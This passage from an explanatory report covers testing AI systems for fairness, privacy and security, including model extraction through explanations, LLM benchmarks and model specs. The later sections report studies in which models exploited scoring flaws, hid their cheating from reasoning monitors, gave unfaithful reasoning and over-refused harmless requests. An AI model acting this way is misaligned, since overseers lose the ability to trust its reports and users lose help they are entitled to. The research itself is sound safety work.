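| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on web text | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The blocklist and the toxicity classifier affected women most, as the paper concludes about filtering in general, but the quality filters removed far more text and more mentions of men. Using the blocklist with either quality filter might therefore increase the share of mentions that are of women. Outsiders often cannot check this, because most of the 55 technical reports the paper surveyed did not fully disclose the filtering.

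*Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American English is still often underrepresented and misrepresented in open training collections. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four training filters and three guardrails, which are models that check text while a chatbot is in use. Among sentences that at least one training filter had flagged, the C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% and 21.5% of the same groups. The rates for ordinary text would be much lower. One filter, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones.

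Two human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filtered text in a sample of 500 sentences. This figure is not a general error rate for filtering, because both annotators were linguistics students and the sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed. The filters also missed harmful material. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, one guardrail classified 2,948 as toxic or demeaning to a group. Looser filtering would keep more genuine text about minorities but also let in more abuse of them, so a developer needs to measure both kinds of error for each group.

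### Turning integrity into a specification

A developer can specify integrity by requiring provenance records, access control and poisoning tests. Provenance records document where each item of data came from and how it has changed. Access control limits who can change the data. A poisoning test adds known false examples to a copy of the training data and measures their effect on a model trained on that copy.

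A test also needs a defined attacker. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences, classify attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy covers both predictive and generative AI, from training to deployment, as HSToday's *NIST Releases Final Report on AI/ML Cybersecurity Threats and Mitigations* explains. It supplies a shared vocabulary for stating which attack a system should withstand, but no pass mark. A developer could combine it with limits such as these, which are invented:

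| Control | Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Share of each group's records with a verified source | At least 99% in every group |
| Access control | Changes to training data without a second person's approval | None |
| Poisoning test | Increase in any group's error rate when an attacker with full knowledge controls 0.25% of the data | At most 2 points |
| Removal of suspicious records | Share of each group's genuine records that the defence deletes | At most 1% in every group |

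Measuring each group separately matters because a limit for the whole dataset can be far too loose for its smallest group. Under Blum and colleagues' formula, an attacker would need about 2.6% of all records to shift the measured selection rate by five points in a group that supplies half the data, but only about 0.26% for a group that supplies 5%.

Strict provenance rules, like outlier removal, can remove data from some groups more than others. If people in one group more often apply through small organisations that keep poor records, a rule that accepts only verified sources will exclude a larger share of their applications. The lender could avoid this conflict between integrity and fairness by paying for additional checks instead of discarding those applications.

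There is little evidence that these controls change outcomes in deployed systems. The experiments with EPIc used public image collections, and the comparison above did not include an undefended model. In the related experiment on the same collection, the attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time when nothing gave the poisoned pictures extra weight, so the low success rates may be weak evidence that the defence works. Another attack, on the bird pictures, succeeded 13.3% of the time in all three versions. None of these studies followed an organisation before and after it introduced provenance records or access control to see whether poisoning became rarer or decisions about small groups became more accurate.

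## Experiments on what explanations reveal and omit

Explanations can weaken confidentiality by helping outsiders copy a model or find out whose records it was trained on. Integrity controls address a different security problem by stopping outsiders from changing the model or its training data. Common explanation methods also often disagree about the same decision, and some match the model less closely for one group of people than for another.

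### Copying a model

The simplest numerical explanation of a score is its gradient, which lists how quickly the score changes as each input changes. For a linear model with *d* features, the gradient is the complete set of weights:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d \qquad \nabla f(x) = (w_1, w_2, \dots, w_d)$$

Suppose a linear model has weights 0.5, −2 and 3. Someone who sees only its scores can submit the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and learn one weight from each score. A gradient explanation of any input reveals all three weights. Copying the model therefore takes about one query per feature with scores alone, but one query in total with a gradient.

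Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this result to neural networks with one hidden layer of *h* units. Such a network is linear within each region of the input space, so its gradient is constant inside a region and jumps at the border. Their method finds a jump by repeatedly halving a line segment. The difference between the gradients on the two sides gives the weights of one hidden unit up to sign, and solving a final set of equations determines the signs. If the units' weights are linearly independent, the number of queries grows roughly as *h* log *h*, regardless of the number of features.

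A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has about 78,500 weights. An attacker needs roughly that many scores to recover them, because each score is a single number. A gradient contains 784 numbers, so about 100 gradients could in principle be enough.

Milli and colleagues also copied image classifiers by training a new model to match the original's outputs, with or without its gradients:

| Original model | Queries with gradients | Queries without gradients |
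|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, MNIST digits | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of each picture, gave almost no protection.

These experiments assumed a service that returns gradients to anyone who asks. Later attacks use explanations that ordinary customers might receive, such as counterfactuals, which describe a similar case with a different outcome, for example the same loan application with a higher income. A counterfactual shows the attacker roughly where the model's decision changes. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows in theory and experiments that the best possible counterfactuals let an attacker efficiently copy decision trees and combinations of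 trees.

Lists of important features seem less useful to someone trying to copy a model. *Cutpurse* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an earlier attack that used LIME or SHAP to decide which inputs to vary next. Across six datasets and five types of model, following the explanation's feature ranking had no systematic advantage over choosing features at random.

LIME also returned the ranges it had divided each feature into, and these improved the copy's agreement with the original model by up to 41 percentage points. But by default LIME calculates the ranges from quartiles of background data, so an attacker with similar data can estimate them. An attack that used no explanations beat the original attack by seven points on models with continuous features. The attacker in these tests had similar data, saw the model's probabilities and knew its type. Magara and colleagues do not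 extend their conclusion to other explanation methods or to neural networks.

### Identifying training records

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained only on cancer patients' records, finding that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested such attacks on six datasets, with up to 100 attacks on each. Half the candidate records were in the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker calculated how much the numbers in each explanation varied, and took low variation as a sign that the record was in the training data. This is because training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, and small changes to the input hardly affect the output far from the boundary.

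The attack using gradients worked on shopping histories (the Purchase data) and Texas hospital stays, where the models had overfitted. On Purchase, accuracy was 100% on training records and 75% on new ones. No attack beat guessing on the Adult census records, where accuracy was 85% on both training and new records. The gradient attack also failed on pictures, even though those models had overfitted. The attack did no better than guessing when it used LIME or SmoothGrad, and the researchers conjectured that such methods were not vulnerable.

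Newer attacks contradict that conjecture for LIME. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, used LIME's weighted sum to estimate a record's distance from the decision boundary:

$$\text{Distance} = \frac{|\,s - 0.5\,|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here *s* is the weighted sum's score for the record and ‖*w*‖ is the Euclidean length of its weight vector. With weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and a score of 0.8, the distance is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6. The attacker first sets a threshold using 30 to 100 records whose membership is known, then needs one query per target. The attack was right for 85% of records on Purchase, 71% on a collection called Location and 64% on Texas. Counterfactuals from one method raised these figures to 95%, 80% and 82%. The model for the Adult data again leaked little.

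Those percentages overstate the danger when few candidates were in the training data. If one candidate in 100 is a member, an attack that correctly classifies 85% of members and 85% of non-members would flag about 16 of every 100 candidates, and only about one in 18 of those flagged would be a member. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attack studies, therefore recommends reporting how many members an attack finds at a very low false positive rate.

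They also recommend comparing each attack's results with and without explanations. In one study they review, of brain recordings, counterfactual explanations raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. By contrast, Shokri and colleagues found that attacks combining explanations with the model's predictions or losses did no better than attacks using the strongest of these sources alone. A service that already publishes detailed probabilities may therefore reveal little more by adding some kinds of explanation.

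Other explanations reveal training data directly by showing the records that most influenced a decision. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost all of some datasets from these explanations. Records from minorities were at high risk of being revealed because unusual records tend to have more influence.

An explanation can also disclose the data of the person who receives it. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and a comparison value. If the weight is 0.5, the comparison value is 5 and the Shapley value is −1.5, the person's value must be 2. Anyone who knows the model and obtains the explanation can do this calculation, even if the person was never in the training data.

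### Fidelity, stability and disagreement

A tester can measure fidelity by comparing the explanation's simple model with the real one, or by altering the features the explanation names, as in the earlier examples. A stricter test is to retrain the model without those features, which requires access that outsiders rarely have. To test stability, the tester explains the same case again after a tiny change to the input, or with a new random sample, and compares the explanations.

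One way to compare two explanations is to count how many of their *k* most important features they share:

$$\text{Feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)\,|}{k}$$

Suppose explanation A of a refused loan lists debt, income and length of credit history, and explanation B lists debt, missed payments and income. They share two of three features, so feature agreement is 67%. Only debt has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 33%.

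Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, proposed measures of disagreement between explanation methods after interviewing 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against. They then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median rank correlations were below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

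Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that many methods calculate different quantities, as with the two comparison applicants in the lending example. It also cites a proof that no method can satisfy a short list of intuitive properties at once. A tester should therefore check that two methods answer the same question before treating their disagreement as a fault.

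*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found across 24 datasets that models with the same predictions could give substantially different weight to the same features. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but models of different types, such as tree-based and linear models, often did not. A lender could therefore change the reasons in its refusal letters by switching to a different type of model, while making the same decisions.

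*Feature salience* (2026) found a further weakness in image explanations. It added watermarks to pictures and measured how much importance common explanation methods gave them. That importance depended most on how much a watermark stood out, and very little on whether it helped to predict the class.

### Lower fidelity for some groups

An explanation method with high average fidelity can still serve one group badly. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average. These are the results for LIME, in percentage points:

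| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Race | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Defendant reoffends | Race | 0.1 | 0.9 |

LIME fits a weighted sum, which may explain why the gaps were smaller for logistic regression. The 21.4 figure is imprecise because the test set held only about 2,000 students from five racial groups. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its values then add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short.

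An explanation can hide discrimination if it matches the model less closely for one group than for another. Suppose a model approves 50% of men and 40% of women, while the simple model that explains it approves 50% and 48%. The explanation then shows a gap of two points instead of ten. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the difference between these two gaps always equals the difference between the explanation's average errors for the two groups.

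Giving more weight to cases that LIME initially got wrong reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets for neural networks but did not eliminate them. Balancing the groups in the training data for decision-tree explanations helped less consistently.

### How much access an auditor needs

Cresswell notes that organisations can also produce explanations that look acceptable but do not match the model. An auditor who wants to check them exactly faces the same problem as someone copying the model, so the theorem by Milli and colleagues applies to both. For the type of network they study, access to gradients divides the number of queries needed by about the number of features. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) reports that, for many other types of model, researchers have not yet established how many queries it takes to copy the model completely.

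An approximate check takes much less work. If the explanation and the model agree on *n* randomly chosen cases, the true rate of disagreement is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or 1% after 300 cases. But if a group makes up 5% of the cases, only about 15 of those 300 come from it, and its rate of disagreement could still be as high as 18%. The auditor therefore needs enough queries for each group. The answers must also come from the model that makes the real decisions.

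Records of past decisions are a weaker basis for an audit than query access. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that nobody can determine from such records whether explanations are fair without making assumptions about cause and effect. Fairness depends on what would happen if something about a person were different. An auditor with query access can change the sex on an application and see whether the explanation changes, but the job history on the form may also depend on sex. The auditor still needs a causal assumption about that link, no matter how many queries they run.

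### Do explanations help people notice problems?

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) tested four styles of explanation on more than 160 online workers. Different styles were better at exposing different problems, such as unfairness throughout a model or inconsistent treatment of particular cases. Some styles also increased people's confidence that the algorithm was fair, which is helpful only if the algorithm is fair. People's earlier opinions about algorithms also affected their reactions.

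Explanations can make people worse at noticing errors. Balagopalan and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw explanations from a bad model became more likely to trust it, even when it was clearly wrong. In another study they cite, the explanations people found most useful were also the ones they trusted incorrectly.

Experts also have trouble when explanations conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. The study did not test how often they would have approved a faulty model.

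### Private explanations, tiered access and simpler models

*Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025) surveys the conflicts between fairness, interpretability and privacy and concludes that careful design can handle them in practice. The main proposals still have drawbacks.

Differential privacy, which Meta applied to its impression counts, can also limit how much any one record affects a model. In its simplest form, for a training method *M*, any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set of results *S*, it requires:

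$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

In this formula ε is a privacy setting, and smaller values give more protection. If half the candidates were in the training data, no attack can be right more often than *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1 and about 52% for ε = 0.1. Explanations calculated only from the private model have the same protection. The guarantee does not stop anyone from copying the model or protect the person who receives the explanation. It can also make the model less accurate and its explanations less useful, as the face-classification experiments showed and *Explanations Leak* (2026) warns. Small groups often lose the most accuracy, because the method limits the influence of unusual records.

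A less demanding approach changes only the explanation. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers and found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work had reported. Adding noise, capping extreme values and hiding parts of the explanation reduced the leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while reducing usefulness by less than 3.3% on average. These changes don't guarantee protection against a stronger attack, and the increase over earlier results is a reason to expect one.

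With tiered access, the public receives brief explanations and auditors receive the full model. This keeps gradients and exact weights away from most attackers, but the public must trust auditors whose work it cannot repeat. Attackers can also still build their own explanations from the model's predictions. Oksuz and colleagues recommend restricting auditors' privileges and protecting stored reports, since a leak from either could expose the information withheld from the public.

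Tiered access is a poor justification for withholding the main reasons for a decision from the person affected. Hamdache and colleagues' attack on LIME needs LIME's numerical weights and starting value, which a refusal letter with four reasons does not contain. Magara and colleagues found that even complete rankings helped copiers little. A lender could give applicants specific reasons and reserve the numbers for auditors.

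An interpretable model avoids the problem of fidelity but gives up secrecy, because anyone who sees a complete linear model can copy it, and applicants may learn to game it. Losing secrecy matters more to a company selling credit scores than to a city like Amsterdam, which showed its welfare model to outsiders anyway. Publishing a simple model as a stand-in for a complex one creates a separate privacy risk. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, the stand-in sometimes leaked more about the training records than the original did, and it could not be withdrawn once released.

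## Language models: benchmarks, instructions and release decisions

Most of the systems described so far produce a score or a label, which a tester can compare with a correct answer. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to almost any request, so its developer has to decide what counts as a good answer before measuring anything.

### Why text is harder to specify

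A lender eventually learns whether an approved applicant repaid, but many requests to a language model have no single right answer. If someone asks for a reference letter for a nurse, thousands of different letters would be acceptable, and the model may write a new one each time because it usually chooses words partly at random. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) point out in *VERA* that testers cannot check such text against one expected output. They have to estimate how often a model fails over many requests, or prompts.

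Nobody has a complete list of those prompts. App developers also give the model standing instructions that can change its answers, so a test result applies only to the model with the instructions used in the test.

Scoring answers by hand is slow and expensive, so testers often use a second language model as the judge. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are biased, and the judge flags 90% of those but also 5% of the acceptable ones. The measured rate is 1.8% + 4.9%, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. With a limit of 5%, the model would fail because of the judge's mistakes.

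### COMPL-AI: from a legal principle to a score

*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed attempt to connect the EU AI Act to tests of language models. It derives 18 technical requirements from the Act and identifies benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) for 12 of them. Each benchmark produces a score between 0 and 1, and the framework takes plain averages of these scores. The researchers, who come from institutes at two universities and the company LatticeFlow AI, stress that the framework is not an official audit.

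The fairness requirement has two benchmarks. One gives the model facts about a person and asks whether that person earns more than a certain amount. Its score combines two gaps between men and women:

$$\text{Income score} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{gap in selection rates} + \text{larger gap in error measures}\bigr)$$

The second term is the larger of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates. If a model labels 40% of men and 30% of women as high earners, and the larger gap is 14 percentage points, the score is 1 − ½ × (0.10 + 0.14), or 0.88. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.88.

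In the other benchmark, the model recommends 20 films, first for a user described neutrally and then for one whose description adds, for example, a religion or an age. The score is the number of films on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The benchmark takes the lowest group score for each of eight attributes and averages the eight. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.13, about what two lists of 20 would get if they shared four or five films. Its fairness score is the average of 0.88 and 0.13, or 0.50 after rounding.

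That number is hard to interpret because it gives a change in film recommendations the same weight as a gap in judgments about income, and some users may want recommendations that reflect their age or country. The income score also ignores accuracy. A model that called everyone a low earner would score 1, which is the score Mistral-7B received. Guldimann and colleagues leave accuracy out because other benchmarks cover it, but those benchmarks test general knowledge, reasoning and coding, so they cannot show whether a model guessed everyone's income.

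These are some of the results for the 12 models:

| Model | Capabilities | Robustness | Resistance to attack | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.63 |

Larger and newer models tended to be more capable and more robust, but not fairer, which Guldimann and colleagues blame on developers' focus on capabilities. Because the table compares different models, it doesn't show that making a given model more capable would make it less fair. Llama 2-70B leads on fairness only because of its score of 0.41 on the film test. It scored 0.85 on the income test, below GPT-4 Turbo.

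Several other scores reflect the tests more than the models. All 12 models scored 1 on privacy because the benchmark could not detect any memorised personal data, and all scored 0 on traceability because none offered a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in the text. The researchers found no adequate test for explainability. They measured interpretability by how well a model's confidence was calibrated, but a well-calibrated model can still fail to give a usable reason for its answer.

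### Objections and later versions

COMPL-AI's developers acknowledge that, without official standards, they cannot convert its scores into a pass or a fail. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) collects arguments from critics who go further, saying that researchers have no agreed benchmarks for bias or interpretability, and that for language models it is "impossible to demonstrate compliance with a given regulatory specification". The second claim is too strong for a narrow requirement such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, which COMPL-AI tests with 74 questions. The models' scores on this test ranged from 0.36 to 1.

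Another objection is that benchmarks leave some risks untested. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the risks listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned false statements and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned self-replication or evading human oversight. But the questions came from only six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, so the result does not cover the specialised tests that developers run for dangerous abilities.

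LatticeFlow AI applied COMPL-AI to smaller versions of the Chinese DeepSeek models and found them good at avoiding toxic text but weak on cybersecurity and bias, according to Silicon Canals' *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models*. COMPL-AI now runs on Inspect, a general testing framework, and has a public leaderboard.

The VERA dashboard, which Quériaux and colleagues built on COMPL-AI for the French bank BNP Paribas, demonstrates how much depends on choices made after the tests. It combines four scores into a "Trust Factor" out of 100, and the top band starts at 70. The last row of this table recalculates the total with the two largest weights exchanged:

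| Score and weight | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack (35%) | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Toxicity (25%) | 0.750 | 0.596 |
| Privacy (20%) | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Robustness (20%) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trust Factor | 66.4 | 67.0 |
| Trust Factor with the first two weights exchanged | 70.2 | 67.9 |

The exchange reverses the ranking and puts Llama in the top band. About 35 points of each total are the same for all four models the bank tested. The privacy check is run on a set of invented bank documents instead of the model's answers, and the robustness check is a simple substitute that gave every model full marks. Fairness and explainability do not count towards the total. Quériaux and colleagues describe the weights and bands as policy choices that do not come from the Act.

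The dashboard helped people read results. Using it, ten employees correctly answered 70% of factual questions about a test run, compared with 45% using the raw files. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, and the study did not examine whether the dashboard changed which models the bank approved.

### Fairness against factual accuracy

In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 received images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google had tuned the image generator to show a range of people. This suits a request for "a doctor", which leaves the person's appearance open, but historical requests often restrict who should appear. Google stopped generating pictures of people within days. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, said the tuning had not accounted for cases that clearly should not show a range, and that the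 model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. Google restored the feature that August with a new model.

A fairness test that rewarded variety in every picture would have given the false pictures high marks. Many fairness tests for language models have a similar flaw. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 of these benchmarks and found that in 32 of them, a model does best by treating all groups alike.

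Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models can tell when a difference matters. Half have an answer that depends on the group. One of these describes a shop that bans headwear and asks whether it could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to accommodate religious practice within reason, so the answer is the cap. In the other half, the right answer is that the groups do not differ. The researchers calculated two scores:

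$$\text{Difference awareness} = \frac{A}{N} \qquad \text{Contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A + F}$$

*N* is the number of questions where the groups differ, *A* is the number of those the model gets right, and *F* is the number of times it reports a difference where there is none. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 right and reports 150 false differences. It scores 60% on the first measure, *A*/*N*, and 80% on the second, *A*/(*A* + *F*). If a request to be unbiased makes it answer "no difference" more often, so that *A* falls to 400 and *F* to 50, the first score drops to 40% while the second rises to 89%, and a developer who tracked only false differences would record an improvement.

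The tests covered ten models from 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on established fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

The researchers then tested three of the larger models with four published debiasing prompts, such as an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, except on a set of questions about which religious groups could claim asylum. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation said after the prompt that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to report more differences that did not exist.

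This is good evidence against adding a general "be unbiased" instruction, but weaker evidence against debiasing itself. Training to follow instructions had improved both scores on the five models whose versions the researchers could compare. Four of the eight question sets also depend on contested values. In one, the correct answer is that employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, and someone who opposes affirmative action would not regard a low score there as a fault. The debiasing prompts also worsened results on most of the factual sets, which avoid this problem, though by less.

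*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a partial solution, which is to ask a model to identify any relevant difference before deciding. This gave better results across ten models and four benchmarks. The paper suggests that models can often recognise the differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. If so, much of the conflict between fairness and accuracy here comes from how people pose the question.

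### US rules for government purchases

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

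An agency could test compliance with the first principle by asking questions that have known answers, like Wang and colleagues' factual questions. Compliance with the second is harder to test because people disagree about which statements are partisan. For example, the order calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma, and many of the order's critics would call that a partisan judgment.

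A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-26-04, explains how suppliers show compliance. They provide documents, including an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and guidance for users, and they give users a way to report bad outputs. An agency can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests or the instructions built into the product. Under the order, the budget office is to avoid requiring model weights where practicable.

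Neither document sets a metric or a pass mark. Like New York's hiring audits, the rules rely mainly on disclosure, although a supplier that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system. A supplier could therefore comply by describing its choices more fully, without changing any of its model's answers. An agency would have to ask a model the same questions before and after to find out whether its answers had become more accurate.

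### Resistance to misuse and refused requests

For a language model, adversarial robustness includes resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick it into giving help it should refuse. The simplest defence is to refuse more often, but this also blocks harmless requests, a problem researchers call over-refusal. For instance, a model might decline to explain how to "kill" a stuck computer program.

*OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) measured how often 32 models refused harmless prompts that look harmful and how often they answered toxic ones. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts usually refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation close to 0.9. This correlation reflects how developers had trained those models, and a better training method could weaken it.

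Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested such a method. Separate models, trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, screened requests to the company's Claude model and its replies. In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) brought the refusal rate on real traffic down to 0.05% with a system that needed far less computation.

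Much of the earlier trade-off therefore came from how the screens were implemented. However, these screens mainly target help with weapons such as dangerous chemicals and pathogens, and an average over all traffic can hide whose requests are refused. If the refused requests all came from biologists who made up 1% of users, one in 20 of the biologists' requests would be refused.

Refusals can also depend on who seems to be asking. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Li, Chen and Saphra gave GPT-3.5 invented user biographies followed by the same requests. The model was more likely to refuse requests for censored or illegal information from users who presented themselves as younger, female or Asian American. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the study is better evidence of what to test than of how current models behave. The experiments on filtering also found that some guardrails flag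 text about transgender people more often. A specification for misuse therefore needs a limit on refusals of harmless requests for each group.

### Does stated reasoning reveal what influenced an answer?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before answering, but this reasoning may not faithfully explain how they reached the answer. Guldimann and colleagues considered such explanations too unreliable to use in COMPL-AI.

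Anthropic tested them directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer C. When the hint changed the model's answer to C, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. They also corrected for answers that change by chance. Suppose each question has four options, and in 100 questions the model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to one of the other two options four times. That is about two switches for each unhinted option, so chance would also explain about two of the 30 switches to the hinted one. If the reasoning mentions the hint in seven cases, the score is 7 out of 28, or 25%.

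Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% for fidelity and DeepSeek's R1 scored 39%. Both scored lower, at 20% and 29%, on hints that raised concerns about misconduct, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access. Claude's fidelity improved at first with further training for correct answers, but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in their scoring. They did so on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

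A model can copy a hint without reasoning, so these scores are a limited guide to harder tasks. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR gave models hints they could use only by working through several steps, and their stated reasoning almost always revealed the hint. Stated reasoning is thus more useful for noticing a complicated plan than for detecting a simple bias, such as marking down an applicant because of a name. Detecting simple bias matters more when someone is refused a loan or job.

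Training a model to produce explanations that score better can make those explanations less accurate. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model's reasoning scored better because it no longer stated the intention, but the model continued to cheat.

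OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning generally made misbehaviour easier to detect. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but it took more computation to run.

### Written instructions as a specification

OpenAI and some other developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These documents are closer to a general specification than a benchmark is, because they also cover what to do when aims conflict. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* describes an earlier version of its Model Spec, which ranked OpenAI's instructions first, then those of an app's developer, then the user's. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* defends this "chain of command", arguing that training models to obey only the instructions OpenAI considers socially beneficial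 would make the company judge a wide range of moral questions.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. A model should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people want, and use judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style.

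This order settles some conflicts. For example, a novelist who asks for a picture of an invented, ethnically mixed army in 1943 has made the intent clear, while someone who asks what the real army looked like wants accuracy. How much risk of harm justifies refusing a chemistry student's request still depends on a boundary and on judgment.

OpenAI had begun measuring how well its models follow an earlier version of its Model Spec, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside researchers, tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from such documents and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. The judges included each developer's own models, so a hostile reading by outsiders is unlikely to explain all the failures.

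For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), researchers generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another and gave them to 12 models. The models differed sharply on over 70,000. On these, OpenAI's five tested models were between 5 and 13 times as likely to all break the company's Spec as on other requests. The models that judged the answers agreed only moderately about which ones complied. Some failures therefore came from contradictions or gaps in the Spec, which more training could not remove.

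Both studies predate the October revision. Shorter guidance may contain fewer contradictions, but relying more on judgment will probably make it harder for two testers to agree on whether a model passed.

### A test that stopped a release

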